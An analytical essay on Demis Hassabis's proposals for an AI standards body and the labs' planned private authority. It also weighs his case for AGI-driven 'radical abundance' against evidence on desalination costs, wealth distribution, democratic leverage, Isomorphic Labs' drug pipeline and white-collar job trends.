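Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* points out that the plan exempts models from start-ups and universities that are not at the frontier. The exemption is a good answer to his complaint for most small companies, but one that reaches the frontier would face the same tests as Google with far fewer lawyers and security staff.

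The exemption does nothing about leniency, and FINRA's own record is discouraging. Kahn cites an SLCG Economic Consulting analysis of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted". FINRA labeled none in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

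An independent majority on the board would help, but FINRA's board already has more public members than industry ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests a more thorough remedy, in which neutral funders would pay for writing the standards and AI companies would pay only for shared testing tools. This would stop companies from funding the definition of "safe" that they have to meet.

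FINRA is also an imperfect template because AI testing differs from its work. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that FINRA's examiners have never had to handle findings that were themselves sensitive for national security. A body with early access to every leading laboratory's models would do so regularly and become a major target for spies. It would also lack a settled science of measurement, since models soon master the benchmarks and can change after a test. The frequent updates Hassabis proposes would help with old benchmarks but wouldn't establish what score is safe.

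Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear, precise plan for making them compulsory. Kahn also defends the proposal on practical grounds, saying it may be the best anyone could get from the Trump administration. That is a reasonable defence of the voluntary stage, but it makes the lack of a date for compulsory testing more important.

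Hassabis hoped that an American start would lead to shared international standards. Medicine provides a precedent, as many countries rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book about Google DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

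Market access would only influence developers who want American customers. As Kahn points out, a government could build a dangerous model for its own military and never offer it for sale. Preventing that would take an agreement between governments, the kind of cooperation Hassabis found difficult to imagine in 2025.

### From federal plan to private authority

Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. Within days, news broke that the administration was considering a similar regulator under the SEC, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it.

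Officials circulated a draft executive order for a new AI regulator, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The existing federal testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was also struggling, and its director resigned in July after about three months.

The laboratories then went ahead without the government. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that the three companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and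 for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. No one had set out its enforcement powers. Hassabis had wanted a working body by the end of 2026, so a launch in 2027 would miss his target.

The loss of federal oversight is a much bigger change than the delay. FINRA can discipline brokers because the SEC backs it. A private authority cannot keep a model off the American market, so the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would still need the government. Any slowdown would also depend on the companies' goodwill. Hassabis, Altman and Musk all supported Amodei's call in September for slower AI development, but Trump dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes".

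Hassabis continued to qualify his support for regulation. In October he said that governments had to strike the right balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). Geo News' *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reported that he had called for "smart, adaptable regulation" in June 2025. The October statement is consistent with that call and with the Standards Body, which covers only the most capable models and starts with voluntary tests. But almost anyone could cite the need for balance to oppose a particular law, so the statement is weak evidence of which binding rules he would accept.

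On 1 December, Hassabis publicly backed Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human instruction. Hassabis called human oversight and regularly updated safety standards essential and said he looked forward to working with governments, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). His proposal is closer to what Hassabis asked for in TIME than a standards authority run by three American companies.

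## Would AGI bring abundance, and who would share in it?

Hassabis thought AGI's potential benefits justified its risks. When Perrigo asked him for the best case, he said AI might cure "maybe all diseases" in the next ten or more years, provide new sources of energy and help people travel to the stars. He compared AI to the cavalry, and said he would be very worried about society if he didn't know it was coming. He calls the economic side of this future "radical abundance", meaning that resources would no longer limit what people could have.

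### From fusion to asteroids

The argument starts with what Hassabis calls root-node problems, whose solutions open the way to solving many others. He set it out for Perrigo roughly as follows:

1. AI helps scientists master nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, or build ideal batteries or superconductors, which carry electricity without loss.
2. Clean energy then costs "basically zero".
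3. Desalination plants use the energy to turn seawater into fresh water, which ends water shortages. Other plants split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel.
4. Cheap fuel opens up space, and people mine asteroids. Hassabis said the infrastructure for this would take decades.
5. Resources stop being zero-sum, so one side's gain no longer has to be another's loss.
6. A major source of conflict and inequality disappears.

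The second step is doubtful. A working fusion reactor would need very little fuel, but somebody would still have to pay for the reactor and the power lines, just as solar power costs money even though sunlight is free.

Water is a good test of the third step because engineers know what desalination costs. Most new plants force seawater through membranes that hold back the salt. Elimelech and Phillip (*The Future of Seawater Desalination*, 2011) put the electricity use of new plants at three to four kilowatt-hours per cubic metre (1,000 litres). At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 30 to 40 cents per cubic metre. Cooley, Gleick and Wolff (*Desalination, With a Grain of Salt*, 2006) estimated that energy made up between a third and just over half of the cost of the water.

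Even if electricity were free, about half to two-thirds of the cost of desalination would remain, for the plant, membranes, chemicals and staff. A cut that large would help coastal cities a lot. But it would not make "all water access problems go away", in Hassabis's phrase, because many people who lack clean water live inland or in places where nobody has built the pipes.

Hassabis could reply that AGI would also make building cheaper, by designing better plants and running the robots that construct them. If so, the abundance would depend on machines replacing paid workers as well as on cheap energy, and who gets the income would matter more.

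The last two steps have a different problem. The world economy has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, so one person's gain has often not been another's loss, yet large inequalities remain. Hassabis was careful to call scarcity a major source of conflict and inequality, not the only one.

### Who would own the wealth?

In 2022, Hassabis told Perrigo that radical abundance should leave "less room for inequality". In the 2025 interview, Perrigo objected that some people would still control the wealth while others might have no work, and that sharing it seemed to require "a major political revolution". Hassabis admitted that he hadn't spent much time on this, "although probably I increasingly should", and said top economists should be thinking about it. He then explained how cheap energy would lead to abundance.

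Perrigo said this did not address inequality at all, because people could still amass wealth by mining asteroids, and land is finite. Hassabis replied that he was imagining a world that was no longer zero-sum "at least from a resource perspective". He said people would probably still want power, and that this "has to be addressed politically".

Most of Perrigo's point therefore still holds. Abundance could make the poorest people much better off and still leave a few owners with nearly everything. Land could become a bigger source of inequality, since people who spend less on energy and goods would have more money to bid for homes in popular cities.

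*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) formalizes Perrigo's worry in an economic model. It treats work as tasks of differing complexity, with machines taking over more complex tasks as technology improves. In the model, automation lowers wages by taking tasks from people, while investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making the remaining human work more productive. Wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines can do every task, because employers won't pay a person more than a machine would cost. Scarce resources that can't be reproduced, such as land, may make the fall worse.

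One reply is that people may always prefer a human for some jobs, such as teaching small children, even if a machine could do them. Another is that people can also receive income from sources other than wages. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares several ways to share the returns from capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that would produce most income, and ranks them by how much control each would give citizens over that capital.

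| Proposal | What citizens would get | Control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | Only through voting, taxes and regulation |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | Citizens can vote as shareholders |
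| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines they can shut down | Direct |

Hassabis's most concrete plan for sharing belongs in the first row. According to McDowell, he told Stanford students in 2026 that if Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he leads, made drug discovery cheap enough, its profits from treatments for richer countries could pay for cures that don't need to earn a return. DeepMind gave AlphaFold away, which makes the plan more believable. But it would depend on the owners' goodwill, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy for the economy as a whole.

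Kate Crawford, an AI scholar at the University of Southern California, made a related criticism on a panel with Hassabis at the TIME100 Summit on 23 April 2025, four days before TIME published the interview. According to Booth's *AI Leaders Debate Progress, Safety, and Global Impact at TIME100 Summit*, she called AGI "a marketing term" with no benchmark for reaching it. She thought the better question was how to create systems that "actually benefit everyone". She mentioned reports of technology that could help the American authorities track and detain immigrants, and the environmental impact of the materials and energy that data centres need.

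Crawford's objection applies even if Hassabis is right about the distant future. Data centres use electricity now, while AI's contribution to fusion is still only hoped for. The abundance may also not reach the people who bear the early burdens.

Hassabis's view of climate change is also hard to reconcile with his answer on inequality. He told Perrigo that only new technology would solve climate change, because people would not act together quickly enough. Sharing the wealth from AGI would also require collective action, against the interests of some very powerful owners.

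### What hold would citizens have on the state?

Perrigo's last objection was that AGI could be bad for democracy. He argued that Western citizens had won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both kinds of leverage.

"Maybe," Hassabis said. He suggested that people might "have to evolve to something else that's better", then added, "I don't know." He said that democracy was not a panacea, recalled Churchill's remark that it was the least-worst form of government, and added that there might be something better. Perrigo wrote in the profile that democracy "might have to give way to" something better, which makes Hassabis's view sound firmer than it was. The paraphrase keeps his words "have to" but leaves out "I don't know" and the Churchill remark, and "give way" suggests replacement more strongly than "evolve"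 does.

Even in full, Hassabis's answer does not address Perrigo's objection. Perrigo had asked what would make a government listen to people it no longer needed, and a better system than democracy would face the same problem. It is also odd that Hassabis was so relaxed about losing democracy, since he had just defended Google's military work by saying that democratic values might not win out.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the objection in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and companies have needed workers and customers. This gives institutions a reason to look after people's interests. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens, and any company or country that keeps slower humans in charge falls behind its competitors. Economic power can then influence laws and culture in ways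 that weaken people's position further. Elections might continue but matter less and less, and all of this could happen without any AI system rebelling.

Trammell and Ho say a similar argument may be "too fatalistic". They point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly and disabled, and that no law of nature stops these payments from continuing indefinitely.

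This shows that a state can support people who don't work, but pensioners mostly paid taxes when they were younger, and they live among workers whose labour the state still needs. No country has tested whether the payments would continue if almost nobody's labour had value. Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee. They give the kill switches as an extreme example, which would let citizens turn off machines much as workers go on strike, but warn that the idea would carry immense risks if done badly.

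### Progress on disease

On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a $5 billion funding round, bringing the total from its three announced rounds to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, reported that this round and the company's $2.1 billion round in May were the two largest in biotechnology that year.

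Isomorphic Labs had not begun a human trial when it announced the money. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results", and Hassabis said the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* that in February Hassabis had hoped to reach clinical trials by the end of 2026. The original target was the end of 2025, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

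Isomorphic's drug-design software has advanced faster than its medicines. The software predicts how a possible drug will fit its target protein and how tightly the two will bind. The company claims the software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases, according to The Paper. But a molecule that binds well can still be toxic or do nothing for the disease, and researchers can find that out for certain only by testing it in patients.

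Another company, Insilico Medicine, is much further along. It announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that it had given rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large, late stage of testing that usually comes before approval. Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so patients might get the drug in late 2029 or 2030.

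Hassabis spoke of curing nearly all diseases in ten or more years, so his prediction can't fail before 2035. Ten years is a short time in drug development, as with rentosertib. Even a successful drug already in its final trial would need several of those years, and it would treat one disease. Hassabis wants to cut drug discovery from years to months, but trials also take time because doctors have to recruit patients and wait for results. Curing nearly all diseases by the mid-2030s would require much faster trials as well as better molecules.

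Hassabis seems aware that AI's promised benefits are not yet proven. At Stanford he said that the industry had to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer "and actually cure cancer", and that there should be 20 AlphaFolds by now.

### Better jobs, or fewer?

Hassabis told Perrigo that in the next phase, AI agents would do the mundane work while people managed them and supplied the ideas. He expected disruption but thought the result would be better on balance, with "more fulfilling jobs", as with earlier technologies. Later, once AGI could do many things, he said the question would be whether societies could share the productivity gains fairly, and then what would give people meaning and purpose.

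By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which could make the phase of better jobs very short. Earlier technologies are also a weaker guide to the second part of the forecast, because the workers they displaced could move to tasks that machines couldn't do, but AGI as Hassabis defines it would have every cognitive ability those workers could offer.

Early evidence on jobs is worrying but hard to interpret. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and name AI as a possible cause.

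The comparison with a trend cannot show what caused the gap. The researchers measure the decline from April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies had reorganised work around AI. Interest rates had risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Hiring would slow if AI were taking over junior tasks, but also if employers were cautious for other reasons. A better test would compare hiring for office work that AI does well with hiring for office work it does badly, under the same economic conditions.

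The study also can't show whether AI has so far created as many office jobs as it has removed, or whether the remaining jobs are more fulfilling.

### The search for a new economic system

Hassabis became more ambitious about economics in 2026. In February, according to Lichtenberg, he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, repeating a phrase he had used at the TIME100 Summit. At Stanford he went further than he had with Perrigo, arguing that a world without scarcity would need a new type of economic system, probably one nobody had tried. He said it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to benefit, and complained that economists who asked where AI's effects were in the GDP figures were too sceptical. In his July essay, he asked what "new economic models" would help everyone thrive, but didn't propose one.

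Google DeepMind has started to fund some of this work. In January it advertised for a Chief AGI Economist (Business Today, *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI*, 2026), and the economist Alex Imas is now its Director of AGI Economics. On 16 September it launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Legg is managing editor and directs the institute with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) listed economic policy among the institute's first subjects.

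The institute takes up Perrigo's questions. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, assess 11 policies partly by their effect on people's agency and democratic power. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title compares 24 measures and recommends building on a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level. This would protect people who lost their wages, but by itself it would not change who owns the machines, and citizens would depend on the state continuing to pay.

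In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (October 2026) discuss when AI would transform the economy. They distinguish an AI agent's competence at individual tasks from the ability of many agents to work together. Imas explains that better coordination could remove a limit on the size of companies. Firms normally stop growing when doing more work internally costs more than buying it from others, and well-coordinated agents could make internal work much cheaper to organise. A few enormous companies might then own much of the new wealth, which is the outcome Perrigo feared. Imas also expects AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment.

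Hassabis had also asked for philosophers, and one of the institute's first essays was by Stephen Cave of Cambridge University. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough and that people must decide what changes they want from AGI. None of these proposals binds Google, and the DeepMind Institute says its essays are not the company's official view.
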